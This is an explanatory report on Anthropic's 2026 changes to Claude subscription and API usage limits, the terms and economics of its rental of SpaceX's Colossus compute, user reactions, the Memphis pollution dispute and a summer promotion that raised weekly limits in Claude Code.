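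In the higher tiers, the number of agents rises only 2 to 2.5 times, in line with the output limits, although the input limits rose 4.4 to 6.25 times. Agents that make good use of the cache send relatively little new input, so the higher input limits help them less than they help programs that read a lot of new text and write short answers, such as one that sorts incoming documents into categories. In Tier 4, input is now the tighter limit only when a program sends more than 12.5 new input tokens for every token the model writes, up from 5 before the change.

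Requests within the limits can still fail. Chen distinguishes error 429, which means that a customer has exceeded a limit, from error 529, which means that Anthropic's servers are overloaded. Raising a customer's limit prevents only the first. For error 529, Chen recommends waiting a little longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation so that the agents don't all retry at once, and then switching to the same model on Amazon's or Google's cloud, which have separate capacity. Anthropic also warns that a sharp jump in an organization's traffic can itself cause 429 errors, so a developer going from one agent to twelve would do better to add them gradually.

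The spending caps can matter as much as the rate limits. Chen put the monthly cap for Tier 1 at $100. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, and leaving out the cost of output, an organization that sent 30,000 tokens a minute without a break would reach the cap in about 11 hours. At 500,000 tokens a minute, it would take 40 minutes. A small developer can therefore work faster but can't do more in total, which is roughly the position of a heavy subscriber under the weekly limit. A Tier 4 developer, with a cap of $200,000, has much more room to use the higher rate.

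By November 2026, Anthropic had raised the output limits further. The Start, Build and Scale tiers allowed the same input for Opus 4 models as Tiers 2, 3 and 4 had in May, but 2 to 2.5 times as much output. This restored the old ratio of five input tokens to one output token, so the agents in this example could make full use of both limits.

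## The Colossus 1 capacity and how far it explains the higher limits

### What Anthropic rented

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its Grok models. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and got the data center with it. On 6 May Anthropic put the capacity it was renting there at more than 300 megawatts, or over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips that do most of the work in training and running AI models). It expected to have access "within the month".

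Both figures describe the same equipment, one by the electricity it can draw and the other by its number of chips. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1,400 watts per GPU. That is plausible, since an Nvidia H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling also need power.

Colossus 1 has H100s and H200s, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and some newer GB200s, from the Blackwell generation. A Blackwell chip can process far more tokens per second than a Hopper chip, so the total of 220,000 GPUs is only a rough guide to how much work Claude can do there.

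Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, said the capacity was for inference. Using it for training would have helped subscribers only indirectly, by freeing chips elsewhere. Anthropic also wrote that it would "directly improve capacity" for Pro and Max subscribers.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2, a newer site. In a stock market filing of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quoted, the company wrote that it was training Grok 5 there. It also wrote that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its customers, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, and that it expected to sign more such contracts. It has since rented computing power to Google and the startup Reflection AI.

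Bloomberg gave a less flattering explanation in June. SpaceX had run into delays in passing data (latency) when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. An aging network and a mixture of chip generations made this worse; the newer sites use only Blackwell chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarized these findings and concluded that SpaceX had no real surplus and rented the site out because it could not make it work for Grok. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that can't combine a data center with its other sites, and has already moved its training elsewhere, has good reason to rent it out.

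These problems probably matter much less for running Claude. When a company trains one large model on many thousands of GPUs, the chips must constantly exchange results, and each step takes as long as the slowest chip or connection. During inference, a small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for any other group, so Anthropic can run one copy of Claude on H100s and another on GB200s, and doesn't need to link Memphis closely to another site. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. A site that frustrated SpaceX's training teams could still be a sensible purchase for a company short of inference capacity.

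### The price and the right to leave

Anthropic did not give a price or an end date on 6 May. Both appeared two weeks later in SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into service. Either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Over the three years, the payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

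By then the deal also included capacity at Colossus 2, so the $1.25 billion covers more than Colossus 1. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports that Brown had posted about the extension.

Musk described the deal differently. On 28 May he wrote on X that it was a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period, and that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June largely reconciles this with payments until 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, quotes a clause under which neither side could give notice during the first three months. With the 90-day notice period added, the deal had to last at least about 180 days, and payments would continue until 2029 only if neither side ended it early. Of the $45 billion in the headlines, Anthropic had firmly committed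 to less than $7.5 billion, which is six months at the full fee.

The deal has since grown. In September, Reuters reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the total at up to $84.5 billion, according to 龙玥 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October put it at $120.5 billion. The company wrote that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. The S-1 gives two end dates for the initial periods, and Cape Fear Advisors counts two agreements. Together, the agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

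| | SpaceX's prospectus, 12 June | Anthropic's S-1, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion for both agreements |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Latest end | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

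Cape Fear Advisors calculated the totals in the June column and the exit dates in both columns. The notice period is still 90 days, but both companies now have to wait longer before they can give notice, and in early December 2026 neither can yet do so. It isn't clear which of the two agreements covers Colossus 1.

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) pointed out that the $120.5 billion is a ceiling, which Anthropic can reduce or cancel under certain conditions. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that payments would reach it between late July and early December 2029. Either the agreements now run past May 2029, or Anthropic will not have to spend the full amount.

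SpaceX's accounts suggest that the extra capacity was still arriving in the autumn. An unnamed customer, "Customer B", provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $1.68 billion a month. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. If that is right, Anthropic was paying more than the June fee but only a little over half of what it will pay from December.

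### What one GPU costs

If the whole $1.25 billion monthly fee had paid for only the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, each would have cost about $5,700 a month, or about $7.80 an hour. This is an upper bound, because the fee also paid for chips at Colossus 2.

SpaceX's June prospectus gives a better GPU count for the calculation, about 325,000 across both sites. On that count, Anthropic paid roughly $3,850 per GPU each month, or $5.30 an hour. This figure is an average over old and new chips, and it assumes that every GPU is always busy. Idle GPUs cost the same as busy ones, so an hour of useful work costs more.

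At $3,850 a month, the rent on one GPU equals the fees from about 190 Pro subscribers, or 19 on the $200 plan. One GPU can handle requests from many people at once, and most subscribers are inactive most of the time, so it might serve enough of them to cover its rent. But covering the full monthly rent of $1.25 billion from Pro fees would take 62.5 million subscribers. The annual rent of $15 billion is half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April, by the company's count. Anthropic was surely renting these chips for its whole business, including the companies that pay by the token, even though it named Pro and Max subscribers as the direct beneficiaries.

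The same calculation isn't possible for the October terms, which include a $3.1 billion fee but no matching GPU count. At the June price, that fee would pay for about 800,000 GPUs, or fewer if the price has risen.

Anthropic confirmed in an amended S-1 of 2 November that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. It took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, noted that Customer B paid SpaceX almost exactly the same amount in that quarter. Anthropic did not name the supplier, so the match suggests, but does not prove, that all of the short-term compute came from SpaceX. The $5.0 billion was about half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

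### Anthropic's other suppliers

When it announced the SpaceX deal, Anthropic also listed four other agreements. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts.

| Supplier | Size given on 6 May | When |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | More than 0.3 GW | Within the month |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | No date given |
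| Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | No date given |

Colossus 1 is small compared with the capacity in the Amazon and Google agreements, but it already existed, with power and chips in place. Amazon's first gigawatt is about three times as large, but Anthropic did not expect to have all of it until the end of the year.

By October Anthropic had committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that a further amendment in November included at least $121.3 billion for Google and at least $110.0 billion for Amazon. SpaceX's ceiling of $120.5 billion is now in the same range. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative size of the SpaceX deal, because the Google and Amazon figures are minimums, while SpaceX's is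 a maximum and either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the deal early.

Forlini also describes software Anthropic built to distribute work among its suppliers' chips, which makes it hard to trace a particular limit increase to a particular data center. If Colossus 1 takes over some of the subscribers' requests, chips at Amazon become available for API customers, and both groups can get higher limits even though only the subscribers use Colossus 1.

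### Why the limits rose on 6 May

Anthropic wrote that the SpaceX deal, "along with our other recent compute deals", had allowed it to raise its limits, so it did not credit Colossus 1 alone. There is a good case for some link between the deal and the higher limits. Anthropic had lowered peak-hour limits in March because demand was outpacing its supply of chips. Ending that reduction without expecting more capacity would have brought the shortage back, and probably made it worse, because Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits at the same time.

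The timing complicates this, because the new limits applied at once and Anthropic did not yet have all the chips.

Some of the GPUs may already have been running by the day of the announcement. According to SpaceX's filing, capacity was "ramping in May and June", so Anthropic evidently received part of it in May. Anthropic had also run Claude on Nvidia hardware before, so it would not have needed months to adapt its software. But the companies signed the agreements in May, which left Anthropic at most five days to prepare the GPUs before the announcement, unless it had begun work at the site before signing. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of GPUs in service that day.

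Anthropic could also have raised the limits in anticipation of the new capacity. The unchanged weekly limits still held back the heaviest users, and the extra load would have built up over days as people started longer jobs, while more of Colossus 1 came into service. This fits Anthropic's statement that the capacity "will" help Pro and Max subscribers, and Amodei's promise that day to pass the compute on as soon as the company could.

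Ending the peak-hour reduction carried some risk because it allowed more work at the hours when chips were scarcest, and that extra work could begin the next morning. Anthropic must have had some spare capacity or been willing to accept a few difficult weeks.

Some of the other suppliers could have provided that spare capacity. The Google and Broadcom agreement supplied none of it in May, because its first chips arrive in 2027. Amazon is a better candidate because it was due to bring nearly a gigawatt into service by December. Capacity on that scale is normally added in stages, so some of it may have been available by the spring. Capacity from elsewhere, or chips freed by the move to Memphis, would also explain the increases for Team, Enterprise and API customers, whom Anthropic did not mention when it described what the SpaceX capacity was for.

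More efficient software could also have contributed by letting the same chips process more tokens. Anthropic mentioned "underlying compute efficiency improvements" in the third quarter in its November amendment, but there is no direct evidence that similar improvements in the spring contributed to the May increase.

Anthropic was also competing for developers with OpenAI's Codex, and Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. On 6 May the company had a hall full of developers and no new model to show them, so higher limits gave it something welcome to announce. Competition very likely affected the choice of date, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic was able to raise the limits, because the company had the same reasons to be generous in March and April and still kept the peak-hour reduction.

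The most likely explanation combines several of these. Anthropic had signed for a large amount of capacity that would arrive within weeks, probably had a little of it already, and announced the higher limits at its conference without waiting for the rest. It is fair to say that the deal "enabled" the higher limits if this means that Anthropic could not have kept them for long without new chips, but not if it means that GPUs in Memphis were handling all the additional work on 6 May or that SpaceX alone made the increase possible.

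The new capacity of 220,000 GPUs also does not explain the size of the increases, which included a doubling of the five-hour limit and an input limit nearly 17 times as high for the smallest API customers. To test whether the limits rose in proportion to the chips, an outsider would need to know Anthropic's total capacity before the deal, the share that went to subscribers, and how many subscribers had been reaching their limits.

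Spending gives a rough idea of how much capacity the deal added. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to Forlini, and three months of the SpaceX fee at the full June rate would come to $3.75 billion. Short-term compute costs more per unit, so the deal added less capacity than those figures suggest. It was still a very large addition for a company of Anthropic's size and easily enough to affect what subscribers could do at busy hours.

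### What the S-1 adds

Anthropic's S-1 indirectly supports the link between capacity and limits. The company wrote that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products and could put those needs first. Forlini concluded that compute is "existential" to the business.

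Anthropic said it uses short-term contracts to buy compute "during periods of high demand" and intends to replace that compute with cheaper, long-term capacity as its dedicated facilities open. Renting Colossus 1, which another company had already built, fits that description.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 46.7 percent from the previous quarter, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77.4 percent. That spending went from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Higher limits would raise this ratio, since they give subscribers more tokens for the same fee. But Anthropic attributed the change to the high price of short-term compute, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

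The added capacity did not end the shortage for good, since Anthropic was warning about capacity again in August.

### What a 90-day exit means for the limits

Anthropic presented the doubled five-hour limit as permanent, but part of the capacity behind it comes from SpaceX, which can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has not tied the limit to the SpaceX contract and runs Claude on many other chips, but it could not easily replace SpaceX. At the full fee, the two SpaceX agreements cost about $37 billion a year. By comparison, Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Anthropic would spend about $45.8 billion on its committed longer-term suppliers in the year to September 2027.

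Either company might want to end the arrangement, and the effect on subscribers would depend heavily on which one did. Anthropic has a financial reason to leave as soon as it has cheaper chips, and Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic would drop. If Anthropic leaves once the replacement is already running, subscribers may never notice.

SpaceX could instead take the chips back for Grok or find a customer willing to pay more. When the SEC asked in May why SpaceX had not filed the Anthropic contracts, the company replied that advanced AI compute was so scarce that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that if new data centers became harder to build, SpaceX could cancel and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have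 almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied on X that the clause worked both ways, because SpaceX's income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the exchange in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

Palihapitiya is right that the clause gives SpaceX bargaining power in a shortage, but his figures look too high. Twice the full fee would be $6.2 billion a month, while Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Unless its revenue grew very quickly, Anthropic could not pay that much and would have to give up some of the capacity. SpaceX would also be taking a risk, because about a third of its revenue apparently comes from Anthropic.

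If Anthropic suddenly lost the capacity, it would have few ways to respond within 90 days. Much of its future supply will come too late. About $213.8 billion of its commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Raising subscription prices would take time and drive some customers away. Lowering the five-hour limit at busy hours is much quicker, as Anthropic showed in March. Under the October terms, SpaceX could not withdraw any of the capacity before April 2027.

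## How users received the changes in May 2026

### Relief at fewer interruptions

People who used Claude Code every day mostly reacted with relief at first. *Anthropic's SpaceX Compute Deal* (2026), a blog post of 9 May that drew on five Reddit threads, reported this reaction in the main thread on r/ClaudeCode, where several users had been waiting for higher limits so they could keep the tool running during real work. The post includes no quotations or counts, so it is useful for learning which arguments people made but is poor evidence of how many agreed. People who post in a Claude Code forum also probably reach the limits more often than the average subscriber.

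The blogger made a good case for bigger sessions. A chatbot user who is cut off has to wait for an answer, but a programmer whose coding agent stops in the middle of a migration or a change across many files is left with a half-changed project and has to work out later what the agent was doing. In a Slashdot discussion of the Ars Technica report on 7 May, one commenter mentioned having read about a security researcher who found a vulnerability, ran out of tokens while refining the code to demonstrate it, and deleted the work. The story is second-hand, and the commenter wasn't certain that the tool was Claude, but a researcher in that position would benefit from a larger session even if the weekly total stayed the same.

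Some users cared more about the end of the peak-hour reduction. On 6 May, Cosci shared Boris Cherny's post about the changes with an online AI course community in *News for Claude Pro (an up) Users*, and called the end of the reduction "the bigger deal for most people". Cosci gave the example of a coding task that used 20 percent of the five-hour allowance at quiet times and might use 35 to 40 percent at peak. If those figures were right, Anthropic had roughly halved the peak allowance. The same task would now use 10 percent at any hour, so a subscriber could do 3.5 to 4 times as much in a peak session as before.

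Cosci did not explain where the figures came from, and the word "might" makes them seem more like an illustration than a measurement. "Most people" is also doubtful, because Anthropic estimated in March that the reduction would make only a small share of users hit a limit they had not hit before. But this could easily have been the larger improvement for a Pro subscriber who worked through the American morning.

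### The weekly cap

Reddit users in both r/ClaudeCode and r/ClaudeAI complained almost at once that with the weekly cap unchanged, some people would just reach it faster, according to *Anthropic's SpaceX Compute Deal*. They were right about the heaviest users, as the example of two full sessions every workday showed. Anthropic had presented the three changes as improvements for "our most dedicated customers", who are the most likely to run out before the week ends.

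A Pro subscriber in the Slashdot discussion wrote that they "haven't seen a change". They had already hit what they called the "weekly model limit" and thought the announcement was no big deal if that limit stayed the same. The comment is good evidence that the change did nothing for this subscriber that week, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic failed to double the five-hour limit.

People take this objection too far when they conclude that the doubling was useless. Nobody on Reddit could know how many subscribers kept running out partway through a session but ended the week with unused weekly allowance.

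On 13 May, a week after the conference, Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limit by 50 percent. The increase addressed users' main complaint, although the timing alone doesn't show that the complaint prompted it. More of the rented chips were also coming into service that month.

### Doubts about whether the increase would last

Reddit users also brought up the March promotion and the peak-hour reduction that quickly followed it, which gave them a reasonable basis for distrust. Without published allowances, users were told that the new limit was double the old one but not what either limit was.

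Some of the distrust that the 9 May blog post describes began before the announcement. One of the post's sources, a thread with a timeline of Anthropic's claims about the "2x promo", concerns the March promotion. The blogger still thought the frustration mattered, and asked Anthropic to explain what each plan could sustain: the five-hour and weekly allowances, what happens at peak hours, and how much faster Opus uses up the allowances. Anthropic could meet most of these requests without promising a fixed number of tokens, for instance by publishing how much of each plan's allowance a few typical coding tasks use.

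A harsher critic on Slashdot, in a comment titled "Nothing changes", called Anthropic a "toxic, opaque company" and said it regularly changed its limits and terms without telling users. Another user replied that this was why they had moved most of their work to models on their own computer and spent only about $20 a month on cloud models, for planning and checking.

Commenters in the same thread disagreed about how practical it is to run a model at home. One calculated that a current mid-range model would take 80 GB of video memory, several thousand dollars and more than 100 watts even when idle, to replace a $20 plan. Others answered that a 16 GB graphics card was enough for anyone who didn't need Opus, and one reported about 35 tokens per second from a Qwen model on a 12 GB card. They also claimed that such models come close to Sonnet, based on their own impressions. Still, a user who can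 run routine work on a local model has less reason to put up with changing usage limits.

The commenter with the 80 GB estimate also gave an economic reason for doubt. The commenter argued that AI companies sell subscriptions at a loss, or to more people than they could serve at once, and will have to keep doing so for about seven years until hardware catches up. In this view, companies keep limits low to slow their losses, so generous limits last only as long as investors are patient. The commenter gave no figures for Anthropic and based the seven years on a loose comparison with YouTube in 2006. The claim about overselling is more convincing, because flat-price plans do depend on most subscribers using less than they are allowed.

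### What users measured

A subscriber could have tested the doubling with some care. They would need to run the same task before and after 6 May, with the same model and effort setting, in a new conversation each time and outside peak hours, and note how far both usage meters moved. If Anthropic had doubled only the five-hour limit, the task should take half as large a share of the five-hour allowance as before and the same share of the weekly one. (This assumes that Claude Code does about the same amount of work on both runs, which it often doesn't, so several runs would be better.)

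The most striking reading from that week came from outside these tests. In *This is the moment to push hard on Claude*, Mike AI Consultant wrote that the weekly meter on a Claude Max account had fallen from 47 percent to 5 percent when the app refreshed, with no use in between. Mike reasoned that the amount used was the same, so the limit must have risen by a factor of 9.4 (47 divided by 5). The post therefore told other subscribers that they probably had far more weekly allowance than they thought.

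The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is almost certainly wrong. A meter also falls when the company resets the subscriber's usage count, and the subscriber can't tell from the display whether that happened or the limit rose. If Anthropic had reset the count earlier that day and the app was still showing the old figure, a little work since the reset would account for the 5 percent. The display may also have been faulty. It would also be very strange for Anthropic to advertise a 50 percent increase on 13 May, a week after quietly granting a ninefold one.

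Mike also argued that Anthropic must have raised the weekly limit, because doubling the five-hour limit would otherwise be "useless". The Reddit critics started from nearly the same premise but concluded that the announcement was worth less than it seemed. Their conclusion fits the separate weekly increase much better than Mike's does.

Evidence from one account can show that something changed on that account, but not what Anthropic did to everyone else's limits. Mike also did not specify which of the two Max plans the account was on. He could easily have checked the change by running a task of known size and seeing whether the weekly meter moved about a ninth as far as it used to.

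Reports that allowances drained too fast need the same caution. Opus uses up an allowance faster than Sonnet. At the rates The Decoder reported in April, a subscriber who switched from Sonnet to Opus because of the higher limit could have lost the whole benefit of the doubling without any further change by Anthropic. New bugs could have had the same effect.

Users also report faults in Claude Code on GitHub, but these reports are hard to tie to the May changes because there are so many of them, made over such a long period. An issue titled "Instantly hitting usage limits with Max subscription" was still open in early June, with more than 720 reactions and over a thousand comments. Users had been filing such reports since December 2025, and a running total doesn't separate complaints made before 6 May from those made after it. A reaction is a single click, which may mean that the person has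 the same problem or only that they sympathize.

### The API limits

Developers who paid by the token had different concerns and commented on the change much less. *Rate Limit Increases Unlock Reliable Claude Usage*, an unsigned summary, welcomed the higher Opus limits because they would let developers run agents in parallel without constant throttling and make million-token contexts practical in finished products.

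The claim about long contexts is true for some customers. The first time a program sends a million tokens, none are in the cache, so all count toward the input limit. If an organization can send at most one minute's allowance at once, only Tier 4, with 2 million tokens per minute, could send a million uncached tokens under the old limits. Tiers 2 and 3 can do so under the new limits, but Tier 1 still can't, although its limit rose by a much larger percentage.

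The same summary wrongly stated that the doubling extended subscribers' usable time "from 5 to 10 hours".

### Musk as a supplier

Much of the discussion had little to do with the limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported on 7 May that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" only three months earlier. He also liked to call the company "Misanthropic". Reddit users joked that Musk was now Anthropic's friend because he was the enemy of its enemy, OpenAI.

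Musk wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. "No one set off my evil detector," he added. He also wrote that "we reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

Critics drew their best argument from that last post. On 7 May, Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide for himself what counted as harm, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". This mattered to subscribers because part of the capacity behind their higher limits now depended on Musk, who had already changed his mind about Anthropic once that year. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed a notice period that made a sudden withdrawal less likely but also let SpaceX leave without showing that Claude had harmed anyone.

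Willison also noticed that, the night before the announcement, xAI had given developers less than two weeks' notice that it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on 15 May. The developer behind SpeechMap, a project that tests which political topics AI models will discuss, had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast and vowed never to depend on an xAI product again. Willison wondered whether the retired models had been running on Colossus 1, which would mean that some Grok customers lost access to models to make room for Claude. He had no evidence either way. Anthropic's negotiated contract, worth billions of dollars, put it in a much stronger position than a small developer.

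Others on Reddit worried that SpaceX might get access to users' data or to Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The 9 May blogger warned against treating these fears as fact, and pointed out that rivals often supply each other: Samsung sells parts to Apple, and Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud even though Amazon runs Prime Video. Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google are closer parallels, since both companies develop competing AI models. These examples show that renting from a competitor is normal, but they are less reassuring about Musk, who, unlike Amazon and Google, had publicly called Anthropic evil.

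### The Memphis site

The objection least related to Claude concerned air and water in Memphis. Colossus 1 opened in 2024 and at first ran on more than 30 gas turbines, each the size of a truck trailer. They operated for nearly a year without pollution controls or permits under the Clean Air Act, according to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*. Environmental groups argue in court that this was illegal. Willison wrote that xAI had avoided the permits by classifying the turbines as temporary, and that credible reports linked the site to more hospital admissions from poor air. He did not explain how those reports separated the turbines' effects from those of other pollution sources.

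Even Andy Masley, who usually defends data centers and has written at length against exaggerated claims about their water and land use, wrote of Colossus, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". Willison agreed that the deal was "a really bad look" for Anthropic, even allowing for its shortage of chips. The timing was also poor. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, placed the agreement within a wider public backlash, driven partly by real grievances and partly by conspiracy theories. The turbines in Memphis are one of the real grievances.

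Stephen Hackett, who grew up in Memphis and writes the blog 512 Pixels, called the news "both infuriating and hilarious" on 6 May. In his post *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, he accused xAI of polluting the city's air and breaking its word to local leaders. He expected Claude's customers to benefit, but doubted that Anthropic could do much about the site as a tenant. He thought it couldn't switch the data center to cleaner power any time soon, but might be able to restart a stalled water project.

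Musk had promised a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, so that the servers would not deplete the city's groundwater. Work on it had stopped by the time of the deal, and the site was going to keep using Memphis' drinking water. Hackett wondered whether xAI had lost interest because it was moving out. Joshi (2026), in *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all*, put more of the blame on Anthropic. Joshi pointed out on 13 May that Anthropic had urged the US government to set targets for new gas-fired power in a July 2025 paper, and concluded that the company mostly did not care about climate or air pollution. The paper does show that Anthropic was willing to run AI on gas, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic approved of running turbines without permits or pollution controls.

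Whether renting the site added to the pollution depends on what SpaceX would otherwise have done with it. If the chips would have sat partly idle, Claude's work increased the electricity they used. If SpaceX would have found another tenant, as it later told regulators it easily could, the effect on Memphis was small and the objection is mainly about whom Anthropic chose to pay. The stronger objection, that renting the site added to the pollution, implies less Claude usage for users. One Slashdot commenter accepted this and suggested that Anthropic scale back token use instead of powering data centers with "jet engines". Those who replied argued about whether such turbines are as efficient as steam plants and did not address the complaint about permits and filters.

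The newsletter Climate Insiders reported that Enduring Planet, a climate finance company, had publicly canceled its use of Anthropic's products over the deal. One cancellation doesn't show how many other customers left. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, so any revenue lost to such cancellations was small compared with its growth, though individual subscriptions could still have fallen.

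The newsletter also cited 27 gas turbines without permits that could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which it compared to 1.8 million extra cars. That figure is for potential emissions, not measured ones. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, the turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, and power Colossus 2. Anthropic could fairly have answered on 6 May that it was renting only Colossus 1, but by 20 May, when SpaceX published its filing, the deal also covered capacity at Colossus 2.

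## The temporary rise in weekly limits and its end, May to September 2026

### An extra 50 percent in Claude Code

On 13 May 2026, Anthropic raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50 percent, a week after leaving it unchanged at its conference. The increase applied to the same customers as the doubled five-hour limit: Pro, Max and Team subscribers, and companies on seat-based Enterprise plans. They did not have to sign up for it. Free users and Enterprise customers billed by consumption did not receive the increase.

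The doubled five-hour limit was permanent, but this increase had an end date. Anthropic wrote in a help page, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), that weekly limits would afterward "return to their standard levels". The increase applied wherever people ran Claude Code, including the terminal, code editors, the desktop app and the web. Limits for Claude's chat apps and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, stayed the same.

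As with the five-hour limit, Anthropic did not explain how it raised the weekly limit for coding but not for chats. The method affects how much coding people who use both can do. For example, a subscriber with a standard weekly limit of 100 units might spend 40 of them on chats. If Anthropic counted Claude Code work at two-thirds of the usual rate, the remaining 60 units would cover 90 units of coding. If it instead added 50 units that only Claude Code could use, the subscriber would have 110 units for coding.

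For people who only code, the increase made up for much of the awkwardness of the 6 May changes. In the earlier example, those changes had reduced the number of full sessions the weekly allowance covered from ten to five, and the increase to 150 units raised it to seven and a half. The heaviest users, whose weekly total had not changed on 6 May, could now do 50% more each week.

### Five end dates

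Anthropic first planned to end the increase on 13 July. It then moved the date four times:

| Last day of the increase | Days added | When Anthropic announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | | 13 May |
| 19 July | 6 | No date given |
| 19 August | 31 | 18 July |
| 31 August | 12 | 18 August |
| 13 September | 13 | 29 August |

The three middle dates come from successive versions of Anthropic's help page, and the last follows from its post of 29 August. The increase ran for 124 days, twice the 62 days Anthropic originally planned.

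Commentators have counted the extensions differently. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, called the extension of 18 August the fourth but listed only three date changes up to then. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, listed four end dates and left out 19 August. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* reported four extensions. That is correct if the last one counts, although Anthropic announced it together with the lower limit that would follow.

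Each of the last three extensions came a day or two before the increase was due to end. Someone planning a big migration for the last week of August did not know until 18 August whether the weekly allowance would stay at 150 units or fall by a third to 100.

On 18 August Anthropic also wrote on X that it hoped to make the increase permanent, but that strong demand might make capacity tight over the coming weeks. Vonk remarked that those two statements aren't usually made together. They would make sense if Anthropic wanted to keep the higher limit but did not yet know whether it could. It was paying for expensive short-term compute that quarter, and the SpaceX capacity was apparently still arriving. Eleven days later Anthropic decided to keep half of the increase.

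### Cowork and the summer resets

Anthropic also doubled the five-hour limit in Cowork from 5 June and extended that offer too, to 5 August. The eligible plans were the same as for Claude Code, and weekly limits did not change, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion* (2026). This was roughly the change Claude Code users had received on 6 May, but it lasted only two months.

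Vonk blamed most of the confusing coverage on writers who mixed up the five-hour and weekly limits. The limits were easy to confuse that summer because the increases differed by product. In June and July, a Pro subscriber had a permanently doubled five-hour limit and a temporarily higher weekly limit in Claude Code. In Cowork, the same subscriber had a temporarily doubled five-hour limit and the standard weekly limit. There was no increase in ordinary chats.

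Anthropic also reset usage for all subscribers several times in June and July, sometimes after a bug and sometimes on a day when OpenAI launched a product. A reset returns the usage meter to zero without changing the limit, so it most helps people who have already used a lot. A subscriber who has used 120 of 150 units gets 120 back, while one who has used 10 gets 10. Resets after a bug can compensate people whose allowance drained too fast, but they also benefit heavy users whom the bug didn't affect. The resets on OpenAI's launch days look more like competition for developers, as does OpenAI's reset of its Codex limits around the time of Anthropic's peak-hour reduction in March.

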